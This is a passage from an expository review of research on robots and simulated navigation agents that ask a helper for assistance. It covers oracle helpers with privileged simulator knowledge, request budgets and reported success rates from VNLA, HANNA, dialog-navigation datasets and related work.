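# Simulated helpers in research on robots that ask for help

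## How a robot asks for help, and why the helper is usually simulated

Some robots, and some programs that steer a simulated robot through a simulated building, can ask a person for help when they are unsure what to do next. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The plastic bowl is safe to heat, but the metal one could wreck the microwave or start a fire. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, so the robot should stop and ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a planner called KnowNo.

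The *helper* is whoever or whatever replies to the robot. It can be the person at the counter, a script with fixed replies, or a language model (a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response). In most published experiments, the helper is a program, and it usually has the right answer before the robot asks.

### Four steps: trigger, request, answer, use

Asking for help has four steps. A *trigger*, which is a rule or a learned policy, decides when the robot asks. The robot then sends a *request*, the helper returns an *answer*, and the robot *uses the answer* by turning it into movement. Failures at different steps are hard to tell apart from the outside. If the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave, it may never have asked for help, the person may have misunderstood the question or pointed to the wrong bowl, or the robot may have picked up the wrong thing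 after getting the right answer.

A trigger can fail to make the robot ask when it needs help. Planners built on language models are prone to this, because the models can produce a wrong plan with high confidence. A trigger can also make the robot ask too often. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define autonomy in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* as the capacity to perceive and act "without direct external guidance", and a robot that asks at every small doubt gives up most of that autonomy. How much doubt should prompt a question depends on what happens if the robot guesses wrong. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if the robot can undo it, but unacceptable if it cannot. For example, a robot can easily slide a bowl back across the counter, but it can't easily reverse the effects of running the microwave with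 metal inside.

The trigger for a request also has to depend on the helper. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a remote operator supervises a robot that explores difficult terrain, and badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the robot's performance. The operator's expertise is one of the things the robot cannot observe directly, so the robot can be right that it is stuck and still gain nothing by asking.

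When a robot asks for help, "Which bowl?" is a good enough question for someone who can see the counter, but someone in the next room needs to hear the choices, and the robot may describe them badly or leave out the one the person wants. Experiments differ widely in what they let the robot ask. In some, the request is a signal with no content, so there is nothing to misunderstand. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) allows three kinds of yes-or-no question, about an object's attributes, location and size. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot compose any question in ordinary language.

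Answers can be wrong, late, missing or vague, as when a helper says "the blue one" and both bowls are blue. The questions a helper can sensibly answer also depend on what the helper knows. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) account for this in the design they describe in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, where office workers can tell a lost robot where it is but do not tell it which way to drive.

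What the robot must do with an answer depends on the kind of help. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the navigation advisor, distinguishes two kinds. In a *direct intervention*, the helper takes over the robot's actions, so the robot always does what the helper intended. In an *indirect intervention*, the helper gives information that the robot must interpret. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, grabbing the steering wheel is direct and telling the car to stop is indirect. Indirect help adds a source of error because the robot can misinterpret it, for example by turning right when told to "turn left, go forward". Even a robot that interprets the advice correctly can make a mistake in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl from its gripper.

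### Privileged information and the oracle helper

Robots need help largely because of *partial observability*, meaning that the robot never observes the whole state of the world. Its camera, for example, shows only part of one room. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In this model, the robot receives an observation at each moment that reveals only part of the world's state, and it must pick its next action from what it has observed so far. In the bowl case, the crucial hidden fact is in someone's mind, so a better camera would not reveal it.

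To draw the kitchen, a simulator must store the position of every object, and to score the task, it must store which bowl is correct. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses the term *privileged information* for simulator variables that a physical robot cannot measure directly, such as contact forces or an object's exact pose. In research on asking for help, the most important privileged facts are the map, the goal's position and the correct label.

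Researchers first used such facts in training. In *imitation learning*, a robot learns by copying the actions of a *teacher*, a source of correct actions that is available only during training. In a simulator, the teacher can be a program that uses the full map to work out the best next action from wherever the robot is. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) points out that the robot, or student, may be unable to copy the teacher if it lacks the information the teacher acts on. For example, the teacher may have the distance to every nearby obstacle while the student has only camera images. Asking for help is one way around this, since it can give the robot the missing fact when it needs it.

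A robot that asks for help needs a helper who is still there after training. Nguyen and colleagues call this helper an *advisor*, who assists the robot during both training and testing. An advisor's perfect knowledge therefore contributes directly to the robot's test score, while a teacher's affects the score only through what the robot learned in training.

An *oracle helper* is one that researchers assume is always present, right and understood, usually because a program reads the answer from the simulator. The oracle of Zorzi and colleagues has a picture of the target object, which the robot never receives. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) gives its oracle stored facts about the target and the room, but restricts what each type of answer may contain, so that a reply about the object's appearance cannot reveal the room or the route. Restrictions like these limit how much the helper tells the robot,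 but don't make the helper less reliable.

Researchers in the field don't think a helper has to be perfect to be worth asking. Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the advisor has perfect knowledge "for simplicity", but that an advisor needs only some advantage over the robot, such as common sense or more experience navigating indoors.

### Why researchers simulate the helper

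The most obvious reason to simulate the helper is that training can involve too many requests for a person to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained their navigation agent for 100,000 iterations with a batch size of 100, which comes to ten million practice runs if each item in a batch is one run. This took about 17 hours on one machine. If the agent asked for help once per run and a person needed ten seconds to reply, the replies alone would take a hundred million seconds, or more than three years without a break.

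Even a language model can be too slow to answer a robot's questions during training. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained their agent for 50 million steps, and they report that having a model answer its questions during training would have made the process dramatically longer. Restricting the agent to three kinds of question let them compute the answers in advance. The need for speed therefore helped determine what the robot could ask about, though they also wanted questions whose answers they could check.

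Imitation learning adds to the demand for help, because the teacher must supply a correct action even in the unusual situations an untrained robot gets into by mistake. Nguyen and Daumé (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, point out that a program with access to the simulator's ground truth can compute the best action in many of these situations. A person would have to work out how to recover from each mistake.

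Simulated helpers also make experiments more repeatable. An experimenter who wants to compare two triggers needs both robots to face the same helper. A person who has answered forty questions in the morning may answer differently in the afternoon, while a script stays the same. A helper played by a language model is more repeatable than a person but less so than a script. Zorzi and colleagues fault an earlier benchmark because its simulated replies can differ from run to run, and because each full navigation run can take up to five minutes of simulator time. Their own protocol tests the questions separately from the navigation and averages the scores over three different models acting as the oracle.

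Researchers also simulate helpers to save money and time. Nguyen and Daumé describe simulators as a cheap place to try ideas, and experiments with real people and robots as expensive and slow but important for understanding how complicated real situations are. The same trade-off applies to interactive AI in general. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) lists two uses for simulated users, repeatable low-cost evaluation and large-scale training data, and argues that a perfect simulated user is probably as hard to build as human-level general AI. If that is right, every simulated helper leaves something out. As a result, a robot may learn in training to rely on help that no household can supply, or score higher in evaluation than it would with real people.

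### How an oracle differs from a person

In 2011, Rosenthal and colleagues contrasted real office workers with the oracle that earlier planners had assumed. The robot could query this oracle from anywhere, with the same penalty each time, and always got a correct answer. Office workers sit in particular rooms, they may be busy or mistaken, and interruptions burden some more than others. The table below builds on that contrast and adds the steps that involve language.

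| Property | Oracle helper | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has the map, the goal or the correct label | Knows their own wishes and familiar places, and often little about the robot's situation |
| Accuracy | Always right | Sometimes wrong |
| Presence | Always there, with no delay | May be elsewhere, or slow to reply |
| Willingness | Never refuses | May be busy or annoyed, and may stop helping |
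| Understanding of the question | Always takes it as the robot meant it | May misread it, or may not see what the robot sees |
| Clarity of the answer | States what the robot needs, in a form it can use | May say something short that fits several objects |
| Stability over time | Same behaviour on the first request and the thousandth | Varies with workload, mood and experience |

The knowledge row is more misleading for some questions than for others. A program that reads "plastic bowl" from the simulator is a fairly good substitute for the person who gave the order, because that person knows which bowl they meant. A program that reads out the shortest route to a towel three rooms away is much less realistic, because few people could give that route from the robot's exact position, especially if they had to work out that position from its camera image.

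Accuracy and presence are easier to quantify. Rosenthal and colleagues use α for the probability that a person gives any answer (the *response rate*) and η for the probability that a given answer is correct (the *helper accuracy*). A request then brings a correct answer with probability α × η. For an oracle, both numbers are 1. For someone who answers 70 percent of requests and gets 90 percent of those answers right, the product is 0.63. In 30 percent of cases the robot gets no answer, but it can at least detect this and try something else. In the remaining 7 percent it gets a wrong answer that looks just like a right one.

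A robot can often reduce sensor noise by taking several readings, but asking the same person a question again may not help. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that repeating the question brings no new information. Someone who has misremembered a room number, for example, will presumably give the same wrong number again.

The response rate does not distinguish people who are out from people who are unwilling to help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) models willingness, predicting whether someone will help from their general helpfulness, how busy they are at the moment, and how often the robot has asked them lately. Because of the last factor, a robot that asks freely today may find fewer people willing to help tomorrow. Experiments with an oracle cannot detect this problem, because repeated requests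 do not make an oracle less likely to help.

### Success rates and unseen buildings

Most of these experiments report a *success rate*, the share of test tasks that the robot completes, with no partial credit. In navigation, success means stopping within a set distance of the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical distance, but Nguyen and colleagues use 2 metres and Zorzi and colleagues use a quarter of a metre, so success rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly. The survey also lists an "oracle success rate", a measure unrelated to helpers that counts a run as successful if the robot came close enough to the goal at any point, even if it then kept going.

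*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends a stricter score that also rewards short routes. It multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took, with a maximum of 1. Neither score accounts for help, so a robot that asked an oracle for the shortest route at every step and followed it correctly would get full marks on both. Researchers therefore also report a *help rate*, the share of steps or trials in which the robot asks, or fix a budget of requests in advance.

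Scores also depend on where the test takes place. A *seen environment* is a building that the robot trained in, now used for new tasks. An *unseen environment* is one that played no part in training. Nguyen and colleagues divide 90 scanned buildings into 61 for training, 11 for development and 18 for testing. Usage varies, and for Ramrakhya and colleagues an unseen scene can be a new arrangement of furniture and objects. The robot may be able to rely on memory in a seen building, but in an unseen one it needs general skill and whatever help it is given. The oracle has a complete map of both, so an unseen building is new only to the robot. A human visitor whom the robot asks for help there may not know the building either.

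## Navigation with an advisor that knows the shortest path

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the advisor in 2018 for a task called Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance, or VNLA. A person sends a simulated agent to find an object, often in a building it has never seen, and the agent can ask the advisor for directions a limited number of times. The advisor is a program that has a map of the whole building and always gives the shortest route.

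### The task

Every order has the form "Find [object] in [room]", such as "Find a cup in one of the bathrooms". There are 289 kinds of object and 26 kinds of room, and the building always contains at least one match. The person who gives the order does not need to know where the object is. This sets VNLA apart from Room-to-Room, a task that *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced, where the agent gets a full written route at the start and no help after that.

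The agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings by jumping between fixed camera positions, or viewpoints, about 2.25 metres apart on average. Its six actions are turn left, turn right, look up, look down, go forward to another viewpoint, and stop. Each turn or tilt is 30 degrees. The agent's only inputs are text and the current camera image, so it has no map and no reading of its own position. Nguyen and colleagues kept only tasks that a perfect navigator could finish in 5 to 25 actions.

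In the paper's example, the agent must find a towel in the kitchen. It sees two towels in a bathroom, rightly ignores them, walks out and gets lost. It asks for help and receives the reply "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". Following these directions takes it closer to the kitchen, but it is still unsure, so it uses its last request. After following the second reply, it sees the right towel and walks to it unaided.

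### How the advisor produces directions

The advisor's directions come from a route planner, which also serves as the *navigation teacher* in training. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, identifies the planner as A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, with access to the full map and the location of every object.

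When the agent asks for help, the advisor uses the agent's exact position and orientation to find the next *k* actions on the shortest route, with *k* set to 4 in the main experiments. The advisor then replaces each action with a fixed phrase and merges repeated turns or forward steps, so that "right, right, forward, left" becomes the reply in the towel example. Nguyen and colleagues merge the repeats to make the language a little harder to interpret. It is still far from ordinary speech, and Nguyen and Daumé later called it "simple, templated language" when they introduced helpers who know only part of a building and give directions written by people.

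The reply is a *subgoal*, a short task on the way to the main one. The program puts it before the original instruction, and the agent reads the two as one. The subgoal stays there until another request replaces it, so the agent also has to learn to recognize when it has finished following the advice.

The agent only signals that it wants help. It does not describe where it is or what confuses it, because the advisor already has the agent's position and the goal. The reply takes effect within the same time step, so the agent loses no time by asking.

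### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent has two *policies*, or learned rules for choosing what to do: one for moving and one for asking. At each step, the moving policy first computes a tentative probability for each of the six actions. The asking policy uses these probabilities, the camera image, the number of requests left and some of the moving policy's internal state to decide whether to ask. The moving policy then runs again, with any new subgoal included in its instruction, and the agent acts on the result.

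To train the asking policy, Nguyen and colleagues needed examples of good moments to ask. Finding the best moments takes a lot of computation, because they depend on the agent's internal state and on a navigation policy that changes during training. The researchers therefore wrote a *help-requesting teacher* with five rules.

| The teacher asks when the agent... | What the rule needs to know |
|---|---|
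| (a) is more than 8 metres from the shortest path | The map and the goal's position (privileged) |
| (b) is "confused", with probability spread widely over the actions | The agent's own probabilities |
| (c) has stayed at the same viewpoint for 9 steps | The agent's own history |
| (d) has at least as many requests left as steps | Two counters |
| (e) is at the goal but most inclined to go forward | The goal's position (privileged) |

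Under rule (b), the agent counts as confused when its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options, is less than 1.0 below the maximum. Entropy is highest when all six actions are equally likely, which with natural logarithms gives ln 6, or about 1.79. An agent split evenly among three actions counts as confused because its entropy is 0.69 below the maximum, but an agent split evenly between two does not, because its entropy is 1.10 below.

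The two privileged rules, (a) and (e), contributed very little. When Nguyen and colleagues used only rules (b), (c) and (d), the agent succeeded in 35.52 percent of tasks in unseen buildings, compared with 34.50 percent for all five rules. With only (a) and (e), the best version reached 8.78 percent, barely above the 6.36 percent of an agent that never asks. The researchers attribute this to the small number of buildings and a mismatch between training and testing. Near the end of training, the agent has memorised its training tasks and rarely makes mistakes, so it becomes biased towards not asking. Knowing the true route therefore hardly helps the agent decide when to ask, and the advisor's privileged information helps almost entirely through its answers.

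### The budget for requests

Nguyen and colleagues reason that asking more often "only helps increase success rate". This is a safe assumption when the advisor is never wrong and never busy, but it creates a problem for training. As Microsoft's post points out, an agent that seeks only success would learn to ask at every step. The researchers therefore limit the number of requests, using the formula

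B = T × τ / k

Here B is the number of requests, T is the number of steps the agent has for the task, k is the number of actions in each reply, and τ (tau) is the share of steps that the advice may cover. The experiments use τ = 0.4 and k = 4.

If the agent has 20 steps, then B = 20 × 0.4 / 4 = 2, and two replies of four actions each cover 8 of the 20 steps. If each reply described eight actions, the agent would get one request and the same coverage. When B is not a whole number, the program randomly rounds it up or down so that the average number of requests equals B. With 25 steps, B is 2.5, so the agent gets two requests in half of its runs and three in the other half. Since 25 steps is the maximum in the tests, the agent never gets more than three requests.

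In training, T is the number of actions on the shortest route. Setting T the same way in a test would reveal how far away the goal is, so the researchers estimate it from training tasks that start and end in the same types of room. This estimate still relies on the simulator's label for the starting room, which the agent never receives.

The budget is a rough substitute for a person's limited patience. It stops the agent from asking constantly, but the agent isn't penalized for any request within the limit.

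### Why the agent copies the teacher while it follows advice

The agent learns both policies by imitation, with training making the teachers' choices more probable at each step. The researchers must also decide whose action the agent carries out during training. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* compared two options on Room-to-Room. In *teacher-forcing*, the agent always carries out the teacher's action, so it never encounters the situations its own mistakes would lead to. In *student-forcing*, it carries out an action drawn from its own probabilities, while the teacher still supplies the correct one to learn from. Student-forcing had the higher success rate, at 38.6 percent against 27.1 percent in seen buildings and 21.8 percent against 19.6 percent in unseen ones.

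Advice complicates student-forcing. If the advisor has told the agent to "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right, the planner computes a new best action from the agent's new orientation, and that action may not match the advice still in the instruction. An agent that learns to copy the planner in such cases may also learn to ignore advice, while one that learns to keep following the old advice may follow directions that no longer lead to the goal.

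Nguyen and colleagues avoid the conflict by switching between the two methods. For *k* steps after a request, the agent carries out the teacher's actions, so its actions always match the advice. The rest of the time, it acts on its own probabilities. They call this method *behaviour cloning under interventions*. The broader setting, which combines a teacher with an indirect advisor, is *imitation learning with indirect intervention*.

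The drawback is that the agent never practises recovering from a misread direction. During testing, no teacher keeps it on course, so a wrong turn puts it in a situation that its training didn't cover. The researchers acknowledge this gap between training and testing and leave it for future work. The asking policy has a similar gap, since during training the help-requesting teacher always decides when to ask.

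### What the advisor added to the success rate

These results date from 2018, and the agent was a small recurrent network, so they are a poor guide to how well current agents navigate. But they are useful for comparing the effects of the five ways of asking that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

| When the agent asks | Success in seen buildings (%) | Success in unseen buildings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.39 | 6.36 |
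| At every step from the start, until the budget runs out | 40.33 | 20.00 |
| At random steps | 42.98 | 25.05 |
| When its learned policy says so | 52.09 | 34.50 |
| When the help-requesting teacher says so | 52.26 | 34.95 |

In unseen buildings, an agent that asks at random steps has a success rate 18.7 percentage points higher than one that never asks, and learning when to ask adds another 9.5 points. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from having the advisor rather than from choosing when to ask. The learned policy does almost as well as the teacher it copies, although only the teacher can check the true route during the test.

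Asking at every step from the start is the least effective way to use the advisor in both kinds of building. One likely reason is that the replies overlap. If the agent asks at steps 1 and 2, the first reply covers steps 1 to 4 and the second covers steps 2 to 5, so two requests cover only five steps instead of eight. An agent using the learned policy also asks early, making more than half of its requests in the first fifth of a run, but it can space them out somewhat.

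With the learned policy, the agent still fails in almost two-thirds of its tasks in unseen buildings, even though the advisor is never wrong. The budget covers only about 40 percent of the steps, and the agent must navigate the rest on its own. On average it stops 5.66 metres from the goal, compared with 11.30 metres when it never asks.

### Direct and indirect advisors compared

Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents with a direct advisor, which carries out the *k* actions itself, as a human expert might take the controls of a robot arm. In one version the agent still received the subgoal as text, and in the other it did not. To compare them fairly, the researchers chose agents with nearly equal success rates on a separate set of tasks in seen buildings.

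In unseen buildings, the agent with a direct advisor and no text succeeded in 32.19 percent of tasks. Adding the text raised this to 34.56 percent, even though the agent no longer needed to act on it. The researchers had predicted this gain because a subgoal also gives extra information about the task. The ordinary indirect advisor, which only supplies text, reached 34.50 percent.

The last two figures are the most informative about the helper. A direct advisor takes over from the agent, which rules out misreading, so if misreading were a serious problem with the indirect advisor, the agent should do much better with the direct one. The difference is 0.06 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Misreading is the only error in the exchange between agent and advisor that the experiment models, and with such regular phrases it barely affects the agent's performance.

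### What the simulation assumes about the advisor

In a footnote, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the advisor has perfect knowledge of the environment, the task and the agent. To say "turn 60 degrees right", the advisor must know where the agent is standing and which way it is facing. A person would be more likely to say that the kitchen is past the stairs, and the agent has had no practice with directions like that. The advisor is also always present, so the agent never has to manage without a reply.

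The "forward" action also relies on the shortest path, though less visibly. In the original Room-to-Room agent, going forward takes the agent to the reachable viewpoint closest to the centre of its view. Nguyen and colleagues changed this rule in VNLA. Their simulator first checks the shortest path to the goal, and if the next viewpoint on that path is within 30 degrees of the centre of the view, the agent goes there instead. A similar allowance covers viewpoints that are too high or low for the agent to centre. If a sofa is straight ahead and the door that leads to the goal is 25 degrees to the right, the VNLA action takes the agent through the door, whereas the original action would take it to the sofa.

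The researchers made this change so that the navigation teacher would never suggest an action that takes the agent off the shortest path. As a side effect, every agent in the experiment, including the one that never asks for help, gets some route information each time it moves forward. This does not obviously favour one way of asking, so comparisons between them are still meaningful. But the success rates are for an agent with an ability that no physical robot has. The change also protects the advice from error, because "go forward 2 steps" leads to the right place even when the agent is facing slightly the wrong way.

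Later papers differ on whether the helper should know the route. The restricted replies in *Ask When It Pays* leave out path lengths and action sequences. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), a separate AI model answers the agent's questions in ordinary language and, in simulation, still receives the reference route.

### Whether a less perfect advisor would be enough

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an advisor needs only some advantage over the agent. This is plausible, since an agent that finds 6 percent of its targets alone could learn something from almost anyone who knows the building. But no experiment in the paper varies the advisor's quality. The direct and indirect advisors it compares differ in how their advice reaches the agent, and the advice is always correct.

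If the advisor were fallible, more requests would also no longer be sure to help, since a wrong reply could send a well-placed agent off course. Wrong advice would be a problem for the training method too, because it relies on the advice matching the teacher's actions. If the advisor said "turn left" when the teacher turned right, the agent would be learning to go against the advice. None of the five rules for asking takes into account how reliable the advisor is.

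*Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019) tests an agent that follows Room-to-Room instructions and can ask a simulated user which action to take next. The user normally gives the next action on the shortest path, but with a set probability it gives a wrong one, usually in a direction close to the right one. The paper compares an agent that asks whenever its two most probable actions are nearly tied with one that learned by trial and error when to ask.

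When the user made no mistakes, the agent with the fixed trigger succeeded in 80.7 percent of tasks in unseen buildings. When 40 percent of the answers were wrong, it succeeded in 56.2 percent, still more than the 47.1 percent for an agent that could not ask. This supports the claim that a helper can be useful without being perfect. The trained agent's success rate fell only from 73.2 to 72.2 percent, but its average number of questions rose from 1.92 to 4.44 per task. VNLA's limit of three requests would have prevented it from asking that often. The benefit of asking more may also depend on how the mistakes are simulated. The program picks its wrong answers at random, so asking again can correct a mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that this would not work with people.

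VNLA's first author, Nguyen, returned to the problem in Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III (2021), *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans*. The agent can ask for a description of its current location, a description of the goal, or a subgoal. The researchers still assume an "ever-present assistant" who knows the agent's state, the goal and the best policy. In one test, they made the assistant uncooperative, so that it gave one of the three kinds of help at random, whichever the agent had requested, but the information was still true. Success in unseen buildings fell from 19.8 to 16.1 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for an agent with no help. In his dissertation, *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents* (2022), Nguyen writes that the realism of this simulated human "remains limited".

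## Helpers with local knowledge and human-written directions

A year after VNLA, Nguyen and Daumé built HANNA, a simulator whose helpers are more limited than VNLA's advisor, which can direct the agent from any point in the building. HANNA's helpers stand at fixed places, know only certain routes, and give directions that people wrote.

### How a HANNA helper gives directions

The task is much like VNLA's, with orders such as "find a mug". The agent starts about 9 to 32 metres from its goal and has 50 steps. It can ask for help only within 2 metres of a helper, an area Nguyen and Daumé call the helper's *zone of attention*. An agent that gets lost elsewhere must wander into one of these zones before it can ask.

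The helpers' knowledge comes from Room-to-Room, for which paid crowdworkers described routes through the same scanned buildings. HANNA has an average of 211 of these routes per building, linking about 125 locations. Each helper can describe all the routes that start at one spot, and no others. A typical direction is "Walk straight to the carpet in the living room", which the agent can follow only if it recognizes a carpet and a living room. In VNLA, the agent can follow a direction such as "turn 60 degrees right" without recognizing any objects or rooms.

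Each reply also includes a picture of the view from the point where the agent should leave the route. The crowdworkers described whole routes, so their directions may continue past that point, and the agent should stop following them when its own view matches the picture. Nguyen and Daumé compare this to riding part of a subway line and getting off at a named stop.

Collecting directions for every possible trip would be expensive. A building with 125 locations has 15,500 ordered pairs of start and end points. Nguyen and Daumé prove that far fewer descriptions are enough if the agent follows them perfectly and can chain them together. In their proof, they arrange the locations in a tree and collect directions from each location to the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps closer to the root, and back again. This takes at most 2N log₂ N descriptions for N locations, or about 1,740 for 125 locations.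 HANNA's 211 routes are far fewer than that, and Room-to-Room's creators picked them at random, so a helper can often take the agent only part of the way.

### The rule that chooses the route

When the agent asks for help, the program scores each route r that the helper knows:

D(r) = the smallest d(v, g), over all locations v on the route and all goal locations g

Here d is the length of the shortest path between two locations. The helper recommends the route with the smallest D(r), and the departure point is the location on that route where the minimum occurs. Suppose a helper knows two routes. The first ends 12 metres from the nearest mug but passes within 4 metres of it. The second ends 6 metres from a mug and never gets closer. The helper recommends the first route and sends a picture of the spot 4 metres from the mug.

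To calculate these distances, the program needs a map of the whole building and the position of every mug, which a person who knew only two corridors would not have. Local knowledge therefore limits which directions a HANNA helper can give, but the program still uses privileged information to choose among them. It uses more when the agent leaves the route. The helper then sends a second picture, showing the view from the goal location nearest to where the agent left, even if the helper's own routes never pass that location.

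Nguyen and Daumé write that the help is guaranteed to take the agent closer to a goal than it was before. The formula guarantees only that the departure point is no farther from the goal than the route's starting point, because the starting point counts as one of the route's locations. Even so, no HANNA helper recommends a harmful route, whereas a real person with local knowledge easily could, for example by sending a visitor to the kitchen when the only mug is in the study.

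The trigger also learns from privileged information. A help-request teacher labels a step as one where the agent should have asked if the agent had not already asked at that location and was either "lost" or both uncertain and wrong. "Lost" means that the agent would get no closer to its target in the rest of the run, so the teacher labels the steps after the run ends. The trained agent asks cautiously. Its predictions that it is lost are correct 76.9 percent of the time, but it detects fewer than half of the cases in which it is lost.

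### What the gap in HANNA's results measures

Nguyen and Daumé published two sets of results. For the set in the main text, they ran tasks in batches of 32, and whenever one agent reset part of its memory, the others in its batch did too. An agent's behaviour therefore depended on which tasks ran alongside it. The researchers recommend the later set, for which they ran one task at a time. Its success rates are up to five percentage points lower.

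| Agent | Unseen buildings, one task at a time (%) | Unseen buildings, main text (%) | Seen buildings, one task at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 8.10 | 8.10 | 17.21 |
| Asks at random | 35.97 | 37.05 | 78.40 |
| Asks after every five steps, if a helper is near | 33.62 | 34.42 | 86.63 |
| Learned trigger, with pictures but no directions | 29.91 | 31.88 | 84.29 |
| Learned trigger, with pictures and directions | 45.43 | 47.45 | 86.67 |
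| Follows the help perfectly | 79.01 | 83.56 | 90.19 |

In unseen buildings, help makes the agent more than five times as likely to succeed. Adding written directions to the pictures raises the success rate by 15.5 points there, but by only 2.4 points in seen buildings. Nguyen and Daumé attribute the smaller gain to the agent's memory of the building.

The gap between the last two rows is 33.6 points in unseen buildings (36.1 in the main text). For the last row, the researchers let the navigation teacher control the agent whenever it was following a helper's reply. The teacher takes the shortest path to the departure point without using the directions. The gap therefore includes every error between receiving a reply and reaching that point. The agent may misread a sentence, walk past a landmark, or fail to recognize the view in the picture. Bad directions may also contribute, since a crowdworker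 who wrote "left" instead of "right" would mislead the agent but not the teacher. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from such mistakes in the directions.

VNLA, which uses fixed phrases, had almost no such gap. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that understanding the helper becomes a major difficulty once people write the directions.

Even when the agent follows directions perfectly, it fails in about a fifth of its tasks. It still has to find a helper, decide to ask, and travel from the end of one route to the next helper or the goal.

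### Recorded conversations between two people

HANNA's crowdworkers described routes in advance rather than in answer to questions. In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded 2,050 typed conversations between paired crowdworkers in simulated homes. One person, the navigator, looked for a particular room, and the other answered the navigator's questions. The navigator had only a hint, such as that the room contained a plant, which was true of two to four rooms in the house.

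Thomason and colleagues call this second person the "Oracle", but unlike an oracle helper as defined earlier, a person can make mistakes. The helper saw everything the navigator saw and, when asked a question, could watch an animation of the next five moves on the shortest path and then had to describe them in words. Because the right route was always available, errors came mostly from describing it.

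These errors were fairly common. In a sample of 100 conversations, 12.5 percent contained an attempt to repair a mistake. In one, the helper apologizes for mixing up left and right. More than 90 percent of the conversations included phrases that make sense only from the navigator's position, such as "turn slightly to your right", and some answers were just "ya", which is unclear without the question. The sample leaves out the worst helpers. After each successful game, the partners rated each other's cooperativeness from 1 to 5, and workers whose average fell below 4 could not take part again.

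Thomason and colleagues cut these conversations into 7,415 short tasks, in which the agent reads what the two people have written so far and tries to move towards the goal. The text is fixed, so the agent can't ask a question and get an answer. Nguyen and Daumé point out that the recorded help is no use once the agent leaves the recorded path. If the person turned left at the stairs and the agent turns right, the next recorded answer doesn't describe where the agent is.

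The score is how much closer the agent gets to the goal. In unseen buildings, the best agent gained 2.35 metres with the full conversation and 1.90 metres with only the name of the object, while the human navigators gained about 8.5 metres. But the navigators also wandered, and Thomason and colleagues got the best results by discounting some of the navigators' movements in training. If the navigator's path passed through the last location shown to the helper, they trained the agent to head for the place the navigator reached. Otherwise they used the planner's route. This simple test of whether a person's behaviour is trustworthy depends on a planner that knows the correct route.

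Most of these projects give the human helper the answer in advance. *DialNav* (2025), a more recent task, uses a remote guide who is not omniscient, so the conversation matters more. It comes with 2,231 conversations between people.

### A trained model that writes the answers

A helper that generates new answers can respond wherever the agent goes. In *RMM* (Recursive Mental Model, 2020), the helper is a neural network trained on the conversations that Thomason and colleagues recorded. It writes each answer using the agent's question, the name of the target object, and images of the next five steps on the shortest path. The agent asks at a fixed interval of four steps, close to the human average of 4.5, so it doesn't have to learn when to ask.

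"Recursive" refers to the simulation the agent runs before it asks a question. The agent generates several possible questions, simulates the helper's answer to each, and simulates where it would go next. During training, it continues with the exchange that brings it closest to the goal. During testing, it doesn't know its distance from the goal, so it chooses the exchange that leads to the moves it is most confident about.

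This helper can give wrong answers even though it always receives the correct images. In the same experiments, one of the comparison models twice generated the answer "you are in the goal room" in a run where the agent never reached that room. That model's vocabulary had shrunk to 22 words, compared with more than 500 for the Recursive Mental Model and nearly 900 for people.

The Recursive Mental Model agent also did worse with the conversation than without it, even though the helper always sees the correct route. In unseen buildings, where goals were about 29 metres away, the agent moved 5.6 metres closer with the conversation and 7.3 metres closer when it received only the name of the object. A simpler question-and-answer model moved 4.6 metres closer. Human pairs always reached the goal in the recorded data, usually after three or four questions.

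*RMM* also lists as a limitation that the agent treats its partner as a copy of itself. Two copies may communicate well despite sharing the same misunderstandings. People rated the generated conversations for grammar and fluency, but no person acted as the helper during the tests.

### Household tasks with a commander who sees everything

A robot that does chores has more to ask about, because it must find, carry, slice and heat things as well as navigate. For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) recorded more than 3,000 sessions in which two people complete chores in a simulated home. One, the *Follower*, controls the robot. The other, the *Commander*, is the helper and has a map, a list of remaining steps, a search tool that locates any object, and a view through the robot's camera. They communicate by text, and the Commander can write at any time, so the Follower may get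 help without asking.

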